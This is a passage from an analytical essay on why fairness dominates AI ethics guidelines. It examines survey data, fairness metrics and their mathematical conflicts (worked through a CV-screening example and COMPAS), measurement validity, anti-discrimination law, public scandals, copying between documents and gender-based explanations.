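Corrêa and colleagues found that civil society organisations mentioned fairness most often (88.2%), while governments most often mentioned transparency (89.5%) and companies reliability (87.5%). These results are consistent with the smaller study, because fairness could still be a close second for governments. Fairness is common in every group in both surveys, and neither provides evidence that companies are mainly responsible for its prominence.

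### Western countries and the rest of the world

The rankings hardly change between the regions that published the most documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* found the same five principles leading in North America and Europe. In Asia, the combined category of doing good and avoiding harm came fifth with 74%, ahead of accountability with 70%, a gap of perhaps one or two documents. The United States and the United Kingdom had the same top five, but freedom and autonomy came sixth in the American documents, and open source and fair competition came sixth in the British ones.

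Descriptions of national approaches suggest larger differences. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* summarises literature in which Europe emphasises human agency, privacy and non-discrimination, the United States emphasises innovation, market leadership and national security, and China balances economic progress with social stability and security. But the European example is a set of ethics guidelines, while the American and Chinese examples come from national strategies, which normally deal with growth and security. Comparing three national strategies, or three sets of guidelines, might show much less contrast.

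The surveys contain too few documents from most other countries to compare them. EngageMedia notes that Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in Jobin and colleagues' survey, although the discussion had also begun elsewhere in the region, including Thailand.

Interviews can reach people whose countries have published little. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. They asked each to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy in their own cultural context. They conclude that the experts understood fairness as equity in access and representation rather than equal outcomes between groups. One expert from Ghana said that technology companies prefer to work with communities that already have smartphones, electricity and fast internet.

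To assess fairness in this sense, the company would have to do more than compare its CV tool's scores for men and women. The people it had treated worst might never have been able to apply online, or might have qualifications that were missing from the training data.

The study is small, and its design encouraged the result. The researchers chose people who knew a particular culture well and asked them for definitions based on it, so the answers were likely to stress what was distinctive about that culture. The study included experts from France and the United States, and concern for access is not confined to poorer countries. Guidelines give little help with such differences in meaning, since culture is among the subjects they discuss least.

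### Changes over time

The rank of fairness has changed over time. Corrêa and colleagues report that in 2014 the most cited principles were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was not in the top ten. In 2016 accountability, beneficence and privacy received more attention, and in 2017 accountability was the leading concern. Transparency became the leading concern in 2018, the year 61 of the 200 documents were published.

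Fairness was already prominent before most guidelines existed, and several other principles overtook it in the years when organisations published the most. The rankings therefore don't support the idea that fairness rose steadily to the top, although the early ones are based on few documents because most of the sample dates from 2017 to 2019.

Later guidelines have also filled some of the gaps. Oguine and colleagues point out that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics emphasises environmental sustainability, whereas the documents Hagendorff compared hardly mentioned AI's environmental harms.

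### Research on generative AI

The best evidence for the years around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 comes from research papers rather than guidelines. Hagendorff's 2024 review covers 179 papers published from 2021 onwards. He coded 378 distinct issues, grouped them into 19 topics, and ranked the topics by how much the papers discussed them.

Fairness came first "by far", followed by safety, harmful content, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and privacy. Transparency, which ranked first in several guideline surveys, came thirteenth, and sustainability fifteenth. Accountability had become so much less important that it appeared only among the miscellaneous issues. Hagendorff also observed that the literature still left out animals.

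Fairness again leads partly because of how the categories are defined. In this review, fairness includes the concentration of power in a few large AI companies, unequal access to AI in developing countries, the lack of diversity among researchers, and the imposition of one culture's values on another. Hagendorff had counted some of these subjects separately in 2020. The review also splits concerns about dangerous systems into four categories, with safety ranked second, security seventh, alignment (training a system to act on human values) ninth and cybercrime tenth. Merging these four would reduce the lead of fairness and might reverse it.

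In a later collection, discrimination was still one of the main concerns but no longer stood out from the others. Peter Slattery and colleagues' *AI Risk Repository* (2024) combined 43 existing lists of AI risks. Failures of AI systems, social and environmental harms, and discrimination and toxic content each appeared in 70% to 80% of the lists.

### Official documents since 2023

Governments have moved further from fairness than researchers have. An early sign was a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 adopted on 30 October 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the code is meant to promote "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Its list of risks starts with weapons and cyber-attacks, though it also includes harmful bias and discrimination.

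Two UK government announcements show the change. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. When it renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, it emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, so the new name may have mostly confirmed existing priorities.

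The change in the United States was more openly political. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, which named fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It did not ask NIST to remove fairness. Earlier guidelines had already neglected misinformation and the environmental effects of AI, so the instruction would widen those gaps.

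Bias also remained a concern in American policy. The same plan recommended that the federal government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Here "bias" means political slant, whereas the older guidelines mostly addressed unequal treatment of women, ethnic minorities and other groups.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Developers of these models must always assess four risks:

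- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The first draft, in November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination. In the final version, non-discrimination is part of a wider set of risks that developers should consider when looking for further dangers. That set also includes the environment and non-human welfare, two of the subjects whose neglect Hagendorff had criticised.

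American state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are narrower still. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyber-attack committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Discrimination alone, such as a hiring model unfairly rejecting women, would not meet the definition, however many people it affected. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

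These documents are few, and all come from rich countries or blocs. Most of the older guidelines addressed anyone who built or used AI, including banks, hospitals and employers, for whom discrimination was an obvious danger. The newer ones are mainly for a few companies whose models can write software or answer questions about biology, and it makes sense for those companies to assess the risk of cyber-attacks and weapons. Anti-discrimination law still applies to employers, and the AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk.

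The prominence of fairness therefore seems to depend more on the kind of document than on the year. Fairness was already a leading principle in 2014 and still ranked first in the research literature a decade later, but it is marginal or absent in the newest rules for frontier developers. If the company in the example built its CV tool on a frontier developer's model, the developer would have to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but checking whether the tool ranked women lower would be left mainly to the company.

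## Fairness as a property that can be measured

In 2020 Hagendorff suggested that fairness is prominent because engineers can do something about it. He compared 22 guidelines and found that the issues they mentioned most often were those for which people had developed technical fixes, or could. For example, researchers had methods for finding and reducing bias in data and for protecting privacy. He thought that accountability, explainability, privacy, justice, robustness and safety were the easiest values to express mathematically.

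A year later Hagendorff went further and claimed that AI ethicists adopt topics the technical community already works on and add philosophy to them. These topics appeal to practitioners because a metric gives them a clear target. Harms that software can't fix, such as badly paid labelling work, therefore get little attention.

In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues similarly find that much of the technical effort has gone into algorithms rather than whole systems, and into "mathematics-amenable" principles such as fairness.

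It is easy to show that people can quantify fairness, but much harder to show that guidelines mention it for that reason.

### Three metrics for one hiring tool

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups of people. Suppose that the CV-screening tool selects some applicants for interview and rejects the rest, and that the company somehow knows which applicants are really qualified. The applicants in each group then fall into four sets:

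- true positives (TP), who are qualified and selected
- false negatives (FN), who are qualified but rejected
- false positives (FP), who are unqualified but selected
- true negatives (TN), who are unqualified and rejected

Three common metrics use these counts. A tool satisfies a metric if the result of the formula is the same for both groups.

| Metric | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
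| Equal selection rates, or statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) |
| Equal error rates | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects (false positive rate), and share of qualified applicants whom it rejects (false negative rate) | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal precision, or predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) |

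There is a good case for each of these measures. With equal error rates, a qualified woman has the same chance of an interview as a qualified man. With equal precision, a recruiter can rely on the tool's recommendations equally for both groups. Equal selection rates matter most to people who think the difference in qualifications itself results from unfair treatment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and university admissions, but hard to justify when a court wants to predict who will commit another crime.

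All three metrics compare groups. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with individual fairness, which means that any two people who are alike except for a protected feature such as sex get similar treatment. To use individual fairness, the company would have to decide when two CVs are alike, which is much of the work it wanted the tool to do.

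Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified but rejected (FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified but selected (FP) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified and rejected (TN) | 45 | 72 |
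| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

The error rates match exactly for both groups, so the team could truthfully report that the tool is fair. But a critic could correctly object that it selects 45% of group A and only 24% of group B. The recruiter might notice that one in three of the people selected from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A, and start to distrust recommendations from group B.

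### Why the metrics conflict

If the company equalised the selection rates by selecting 45 people from group B, where only 20 are qualified, at least 25 of those selected would be unqualified, and the tool's precision for that group would be at most about 44%. If it instead selected only 24 people from group A, it would reject at least 26 of the 50 who are qualified.

The company could also equalise precision. If the tool selected 2 of the unqualified applicants in group B rather than 8, then 16 of the 18 people selected from that group would be qualified, or 89%, the same as in group A. But the false positive rate would be 2.5% in group B and still 10% in group A, so an unqualified applicant from group A would be four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

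Chouldechova proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who are qualified. Call the base rate *p*, the precision PPV (for positive predictive value), and the two error rates FPR and FNR. In a group of *N* people, the tool produces (1 − FNR) × *p* × *N* true positives and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* false positives. By the definition of precision, the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting these together gives

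FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the only term on the right that can differ is *p* / (1 − *p*). This term is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so group A's false positive rate is four times group B's. A useful tool can avoid the conflict only if it never selects an unqualified person, which makes both false positive rates zero.

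The proof helped explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, answered that high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates are the same for both groups, the formula gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants at these base rates.

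Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Applied to the CV tool, their three conditions are:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
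- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate *p*. The other two conditions require qualified people to have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and unqualified people to have the same average score, *y*. Then *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p* × (1 − *x*). For group A, with a base rate of 50%, this gives *y* = 1 − *x*. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it gives 4*y* = 1 − *x*. Both equations hold only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, so every qualified person must score 100% and every unqualified person must score zero.

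Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the tool with a person does not avoid the problem.

A company can satisfy any one of the metrics in the example, and the conflict between them disappears when base rates are equal, so Hagendorff goes too far in reading this result as making fairness an unachievable ideal. But the company does have to choose a metric, and mathematics does not settle the choice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many disputes about fairness metrics are really disputes about values. It says people should debate those values openly, because those most affected by a system are often the least able to follow an argument in formulas.

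### Toolkits and published measures

Several technology companies have built software to help measure fairness, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google's Facets and What-If Tool, Microsoft's Fairlearn, and Facebook's Fairness Flow. A team can use tools like these to calculate metrics for its own model, and some of them can also reduce the measured differences.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues divide the methods for reducing bias by when a team applies them. Before training, the team can rebalance the data. During training, it can add a fairness constraint to the goal the model optimises. Afterwards, it can change some of the model's decisions, for example by setting a lower cut-off score for group B.

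Researchers have produced far more ways to measure fairness than any other principle. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in guidelines. Fairness accounted for 367 of the measures (46.4%), transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, including responsibility, non-maleficence and sustainability, had 79 measures between them.

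Most of the fairness measures (87.5%) assessed the model or its output. Such measures would detect that the CV tool ranked women lower, but not that recruiters ignored its recommendations more often when the applicant was a woman.

*Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the search more fully. The researchers searched the publications of two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, for papers from January 2017 to August 2023. They then checked reference lists, which led them to influential papers from 2011 to 2016, and asked three experts for suggestions. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 593 papers in full and kept 257.

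This method limits what readers can conclude from the percentages. The search terms came from the principles in guidelines, so the sample was unlikely to include measures of anything the guidelines ignore. Sociologists or lawyers may have ways of assessing responsibility that a search of computing papers would miss. The sample also excludes work without peer review and measures for physical systems such as self-driving cars, and it ends before researchers had published much of their work on chatbots.

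The team also tried 20 versions of its search query for fairness and only 5 for responsibility, because some principles needed more fine-tuning to produce relevant results. That may have raised the fairness count a little, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. A bigger problem is that the team counted measures rather than papers, so a paper that compares ten similar fairness formulas can count ten times. The dataset article gives the share of fairness as 45.0% rather than 46.4%, probably because it divides by a larger total in which a measure that covers two principles counts twice.

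People can measure a property without knowing what result is acceptable. Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. Most of the stated criteria were for fairness and required some form of equality between groups, which real systems seldom achieve.

Practitioners therefore often use rules of thumb, such as requiring the disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. In the example the ratio is 53%, so the tool would fail this test despite its equal error rates.

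The review also found that none of the 257 papers traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to harm that users experienced. They therefore give no evidence that a smaller difference in error rates means less harm, though it may well.

### What a number leaves out

The worked example assumed that the company knows who is qualified, but nobody can observe this directly. Jacobs and Wallach call such a quality a construct, meaning that people have to infer it from things they can observe. They argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from a mismatch between the construct and what people measure in its place.

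*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of measuring an employee's quality by past salary. If a company has paid women less for the same work, a tool trained on salaries will learn to rate women as worse employees. A fairness metric that uses the same salaries as its "correct" answers may still show equal error rates for men and women. The company also never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot count its false negatives without further assumptions.

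The COMPAS figures have the same weakness. The developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but some people commit crimes without being caught, and the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The base rates of 51% and 39% are therefore rates of recorded reoffending, and the true rates could be closer together or further apart. The proof still holds, but what it implies about a real system depends on how accurate the measured base rates are.

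For generative AI, even what to count is unsettled. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) criticises researchers for measuring unfairness without first defining it for the setting, which makes the results ambiguous. The CV tool at least makes decisions that a team can sort into four sets. When a chatbot helps people write their applications, there is no list of selected applicants and often no single correct answer. Someone first has to decide what would count as unfair help, such as shorter replies, less ambitious suggestions or a condescending tone.

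Anyone who computes a fairness metric also has to define the groups it compares. Hagendorff objects that categories such as race and gender can be too rigid, because they turn social relations into fixed attributes. The choice of groups also affects which disparities are found. A tool could treat men and women equally on average, and older and younger people equally on average, but still mark down older women. Chouldechova's analysis covers two of the six racial groups in the Broward County data. Those two groups make up 85% of the defendants, and leaving out small groups is normal in statistics, but the results don't cover the other 15%.

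This is a reason to choose groups carefully, not to stop using them. If the company in the example kept no record of sex, it would find it very hard to discover that its tool ranked women lower.

The same error can also do very different amounts of harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. The difference between two groups' average penalties is then the difference in how often they are rated high-risk, multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If those rates differ by 10 percentage points, one group's penalties average one month longer when the maximum and minimum are ten months apart, and one year longer when they are ten years apart. Some courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a person wrongly rated high-risk may benefit from the mistake.

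Hagendorff points out that even if mistakes are evenly distributed, some of the people affected are better able than others to notice them, complain and go to court. A metric calculated from the tool's output does not measure these differences.

Hagendorff's strongest example is about whether to use a system at all. Face recognition systems have made more errors on women and people of colour, and critics have treated this as a problem of fairness. If developers correct it, the systems become better at identifying those same people, and companies or governments can use them for surveillance. Hagendorff accepts that errors do harm too, for instance by casting suspicion on the wrong person. But he objects that people who demand only equal accuracy have already assumed the technology is legitimate.

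A team can measure a system's error rates and also ask whether it should build the system, but it can't settle the second question with a fairness metric, whatever the metric's value. A guideline that reduces fairness to a metric therefore leaves that question unanswered.

Despite these faults, formulas can make an argument more precise. ProPublica and Northpointe both claimed to have the facts on their side, but the mathematics showed that they were using different definitions of fairness and that no tool could satisfy both. A guideline that only recommends fairness does not reveal this conflict.

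### Does measurability explain the guidelines?

Hagendorff's own table partly supports his explanation. Privacy and fairness, which have well-developed technical methods, appear in the most documents, but accountability and the common good, which nobody has a formula for, are close behind. Explainability has a large technical literature but appears in fewer than half of the documents, unless one counts transparency with it.

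Hagendorff counts accountability among the values that are easiest to express mathematically, but this is true of only a small part of it. Software can log who changed a CV-screening tool and when, but a log cannot establish whether the developer, the recruiter or the head of product should answer to a rejected applicant. If a log were enough to make accountability calculable, almost any principle would qualify, and Hagendorff's explanation that guidelines favour calculable values would be very hard to disprove.

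Comparing the survey by Jobin and colleagues with the one by Rismani and colleagues is a better test, because both use the same eleven principles. Fairness, transparency and privacy are common in both guidelines and measures, as Hagendorff would expect, but other principles do not fit this pattern. Most of the guidelines include responsibility and non-maleficence, yet these are among seven principles that together have 79 measures. Trust alone has 84 measures but appears in only a third of the guidelines.

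Energy use is another difficult case for the explanation. Electricity is easier to measure than fairness, since a meter gives a figure in kilowatt-hours and nobody disputes the definition. Researchers have also proposed ways to estimate the energy use and emissions of AI systems. Technical fixes can reduce energy use too, since engineers can make models and hardware more efficient. But hidden costs such as energy were among the least common subjects in the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed.

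It is also unclear how much the guidelines' writers knew about the technical work. Hagendorff found that almost all the documents suggested that technical solutions exist for many of the problems, but only two contained any technical explanations, and those were sparse. A general belief that engineers could solve these problems may therefore have influenced the writers more than any particular metric did.

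The dates fit his explanation better. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces mathematical definitions of fairness in educational and employment testing back half a century, and some early definitions are identical to those in machine learning. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), this research emerged after the United States passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and within a few years researchers had found that some ideas of fairness were incompatible with one another. Kleinberg and colleagues published their proof in September 2016, before most AI ethics guidelines existed. Metrics were therefore available to anyone who wrote a guideline in 2018, the year with the most guidelines in Corrêa and colleagues' sample.

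The company toolkits came too late to influence the early guidelines much, since most date from around 2018, when fairness was already an established principle.

AI ethics guidelines probably influenced many later measures, rather than the reverse. Rismani and colleagues write that researchers developed many of these measures to put AI ethics principles into practice. When dozens of guidelines say that AI should be fair, a researcher has a good reason to propose another fairness metric and can cite the guidelines to justify it. The review cannot establish how often this happened, because its main search began in 2017 and it found older papers only through references and recommendations.

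Measurability seems to explain what people did about fairness better than it explains why guidelines mention it. Once guidelines included fairness, engineers had formulas they could apply, while people who wanted to act on responsibility or the common good had much less to start from. The formulas came out of disputes over tests used in American schools and workplaces after 1964, so anti-discrimination law may have made fairness prominent in both the mathematics and the guidelines.

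## Law, public scandals, copying and the authors' interests

### Anti-discrimination law and human rights

Organisations that wrote AI guidelines in 2018 could take the duty to treat people equally from existing law. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law unintentionally by using a test that excludes far more black applicants than white ones and has no clear relation to the job. The 80% rule of thumb for comparing selection rates comes from 1978 federal guidelines on such tests. The European Union has similar rules for employers, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination more generally. These laws would cover the CV-screening tool even without AI guidelines.

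If authors took fairness from the law, it should appear in guidelines before the best-known AI scandals, and the dates are consistent with this. In May 2014 a White House report on big data warned that automated analysis could undermine civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. Fairness was also among the most cited principles in the few documents from that year that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed.

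The most direct evidence comes from Europe. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, quotes the European Commission's announcement that it would develop its AI guidelines "on the basis of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights". He asks why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to apply to digital technology, since people can already claim them in court.

Much of the legal content then disappeared. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, point out that the December 2018 draft called fundamental rights the "bedrock" of its principles but reduced them to five short instructions: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. A rejected job applicant can sue an employer for discrimination, but not for failing to "do good".

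The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, also connects fairness with rights. According to *The Gender Code* (2025), the OECD's recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 and amended in 2024, now puts fairness and privacy under respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The recommendation is brief and general, and does not discuss bias in detail.

A larger collection of documents provides some statistical support for a connection between fairness and regulation. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) used keywords to sort 436 English-language documents by theme. It found the fairness theme in 48% of them, the regulation theme in 51% and both in 37%. So about 77% of the documents on fairness also dealt with regulation, compared with about 27% of the rest. The true connection is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the regulation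 keywords included "discrimination" and "harm", which anyone writing about unfair treatment is likely to use, and because a long document has more chances to contain every keyword.

Gornet and colleagues also found little discussion of social justice in the collection as a whole, even though sexism, racism and labour inequality are well-documented problems in AI. One would expect this if authors had started from a legal duty not to discriminate rather than a political demand for equality.

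Human rights in general explain the focus on fairness less well than anti-discrimination law does. Palladino, in *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, coded 61 guidelines and recorded which ideas appeared in the same paragraph. Human rights were tied especially closely to privacy. Preventing bias appeared in 48 of the guidelines and human rights in only 31, so at least 17 covered bias without mentioning human rights. Human rights law also covers far more than the guidelines do. Wagner notes that a European advisory group's statement, which the Commission used as a source, left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights but added sustainability.

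The American military is an exception. In November 2019 an advisory board to the Department of Defense recommended principles for AI in warfare. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, reports in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that the principles avoided the word "fairness" because the Pentagon believes "that fights should not be fair". Anti-discrimination law does not govern how an army treats its enemy, so the omission makes sense. The board still recommended avoiding unintended bias, under the heading "equitable". A biased system for recognising targets is also inaccurate, which is a reason to worry about bias whatever the law requires.

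### Three public cases

Scandals may have persuaded authors that the legal duty applied to software. The first was ProPublica's May 2016 report on the racial gap in how often COMPAS mistakenly rated people high-risk.

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

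In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool much like the one in the example. A team had been working since 2014 on a program that rated applicants from one to five stars. Trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", as well as graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the program to ignore these terms but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

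The table lists these cases with other controversies and the main guidelines and tools of the period. Most of the 2018 dates come from Ochigame's article.

| Date | Case or controversy | Guideline or tool |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | ProPublica on COMPAS | |
| January 2018 | | Microsoft's principles, starting with fairness |
| February 2018 | *Gender Shades* | |
| March 2018 | Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data; Google's Pentagon contract | |
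| May 2018 | Amazon's sale of face recognition to police | Facebook's Fairness Flow |
| June 2018 | Microsoft's contract with the immigration agency ICE | Google's "responsible practices" |
| September 2018 | IBM's work with the New York police | IBM's AI Fairness 360 |
| October 2018 | Amazon's hiring tool | |
| December 2018 | | Draft European guidelines |
| May and June 2019 | | OECD and G20 principles |

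Only COMPAS came early enough to influence most of the guidelines. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022) notes that 88% of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' survey appeared after 2016. In his introduction to the essay collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Ben Green reports that the number of new documents in Fjeld and colleagues' sample rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Microsoft put fairness first in its list a month before *Gender Shades* came out, and Reuters wrote about Amazon's tool near the end of the year with the most guidelines.

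The cases could still have made later authors write more about bias, or write about it more concretely. Counting the guidelines that cite COMPAS, *Gender Shades* or Amazon would help test this.

But publicity alone can't explain why authors chose fairness over other subjects. Green lists four kinds of controversy that turned the public against technology companies: disinformation in the 2016 American election, Cambridge Analytica, contracts with the military and ICE, and biased algorithms. Disinformation received enormous attention, and some commentators blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory, but it was one of the least developed subjects in the 112 documents Schiff and colleagues reviewed.

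### Copying between documents

A company writing principles for its CV tool would probably begin by reading other companies' principles. In 2021 Hagendorff argued that guidelines across the field are written this way. He called them "mere echoes of each other" and said this had made it hard for AI ethics to take up new subjects. His evidence was how similar the guidelines are.

Similarity is weak evidence of copying, because two documents can resemble each other when neither author has seen the other's work. An American bank and a French ministry might both include non-discrimination because the law in both countries requires it. Showing copying would require more specific evidence, such as shared wording, a citation, the same people working on both documents, or a statement by the authors that they used an earlier text.

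A few cases meet this standard. The OECD (2019) adopted its recommendation on 22 May 2019 and records that the AI principles G20 leaders welcomed the following month were drawn from it. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019) lists the five themes that the two sets of principles share, including "human-centred values and fairness". A survey that included both documents would count two mentions of fairness, although both came from one drafting process.

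The European guidelines can also be traced to earlier work. The Commission said they would build on a statement by its existing ethics advisory group. Their draft principles closely match those the AI4People project had published shortly before. AI4People had compared six earlier sets of principles, including the advisory group's, and combined them into beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who chaired AI4People's scientific committee, was also on the Commission's expert group, as Floridi (2019) discloses.

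Many authors evidently knew of earlier guidelines, because Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their documents by following references in others. But a citation doesn't show that the cited document was the source of a particular principle.

Larger studies have measured similarity without establishing who borrowed from whom. Palladino linked each of 61 guidelines to the ideas it contained and found that they formed a single network with no separate groups. This is unsurprising, since 54 of the guidelines mentioned transparency and that alone would connect them. He concluded that the authors shared a vocabulary but not a framework, because they combined the same principles with different requirements. Gornet and colleagues compared vocabulary across the documents they studied but did not trace borrowing either.

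Harrison (2024) compared the American and European approaches to AI ethics from 2018 to 2023 and found that the American approach had become closely aligned with the European one, especially on "trustworthy AI". Harrison attributes this mainly to emulation and competition. That is plausible, but it concerns the approach as a whole rather than fairness specifically, for which the United States had its own civil rights law to draw on.

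Copying can explain why fairness spread, but not why it was in the documents that people copied. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 were among the most influential early guidelines, and California's legislature formally supported them, but none of the 23 principles is about discrimination. If later authors had simply repeated prominent early texts, many lists would cover an AI arms race or superintelligence instead of fairness. Authors evidently selected from what they read and had some reason for choosing fairness.

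### Men, women and the ethics of care

Hagendorff suggested in 2020 that guidelines concentrate on fairness partly because of who wrote them. He drew on the American psychologist Carol Gilligan, whose book *In a Different Voice* (1982) contrasted an ethics of justice, which applies rules and rights, with an ethics of care, which starts from relationships and people's particular needs. In Hagendorff's summary, Gilligan showed that men typically approach moral problems through justice and women through care. He saw accountability, privacy and fairness as products of the "male way" of thinking, and observed that almost no guideline discussed AI in terms of care, help, welfare or ecological networks.

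Hagendorff supported this by counting authors. Half of his 22 guidelines named their authors, and 55 of the 132 people named were women (41.7%). Without the four reports from AI Now, an organisation led by women, the share fell to 31.3%. It was lowest, at 7.7%, in the principles of Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT ML), a research community that focuses on technical solutions. He added that the AI Now reports paid the most attention to AI's social and ecological setting, as he would expect from an ethics of care.

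These figures are weak evidence. The 7.7% is one woman among the 13 people who wrote a single document. Some people wrote more than one of the AI Now reports, so the 132 names represent fewer than 132 people. There are no figures for the other half of the sample, which includes the lists from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. The European guidelines, which eight women and ten men wrote, according to Hagendorff's count, include fairness among their seven requirements.

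AI Now, an organisation led by women, is a difficult case for the theory because it did not neglect fairness in favour of care. Bias and inclusion was one of the four themes of its 2017 report. Women also did much of the research that made fairness prominent. Cynthia Dwork was the lead author of the 2012 paper that, according to Ochigame, arguably began the study of algorithmic fairness. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote *Gender Shades*, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved one of the main results on conflicting metrics.

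Later research also found a much smaller difference between men and women than Hagendorff's summary implies. In 2000 the psychologists Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 113 studies of moral reasoning. Women scored higher on care by 0.28 standard deviations, and men scored higher on justice by 0.19. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would score higher on care than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Nearly three-quarters of the studies had found no significant difference. Replacing all of a guideline's male authors with women would therefore be unlikely to change it much through differences in moral reasoning alone.

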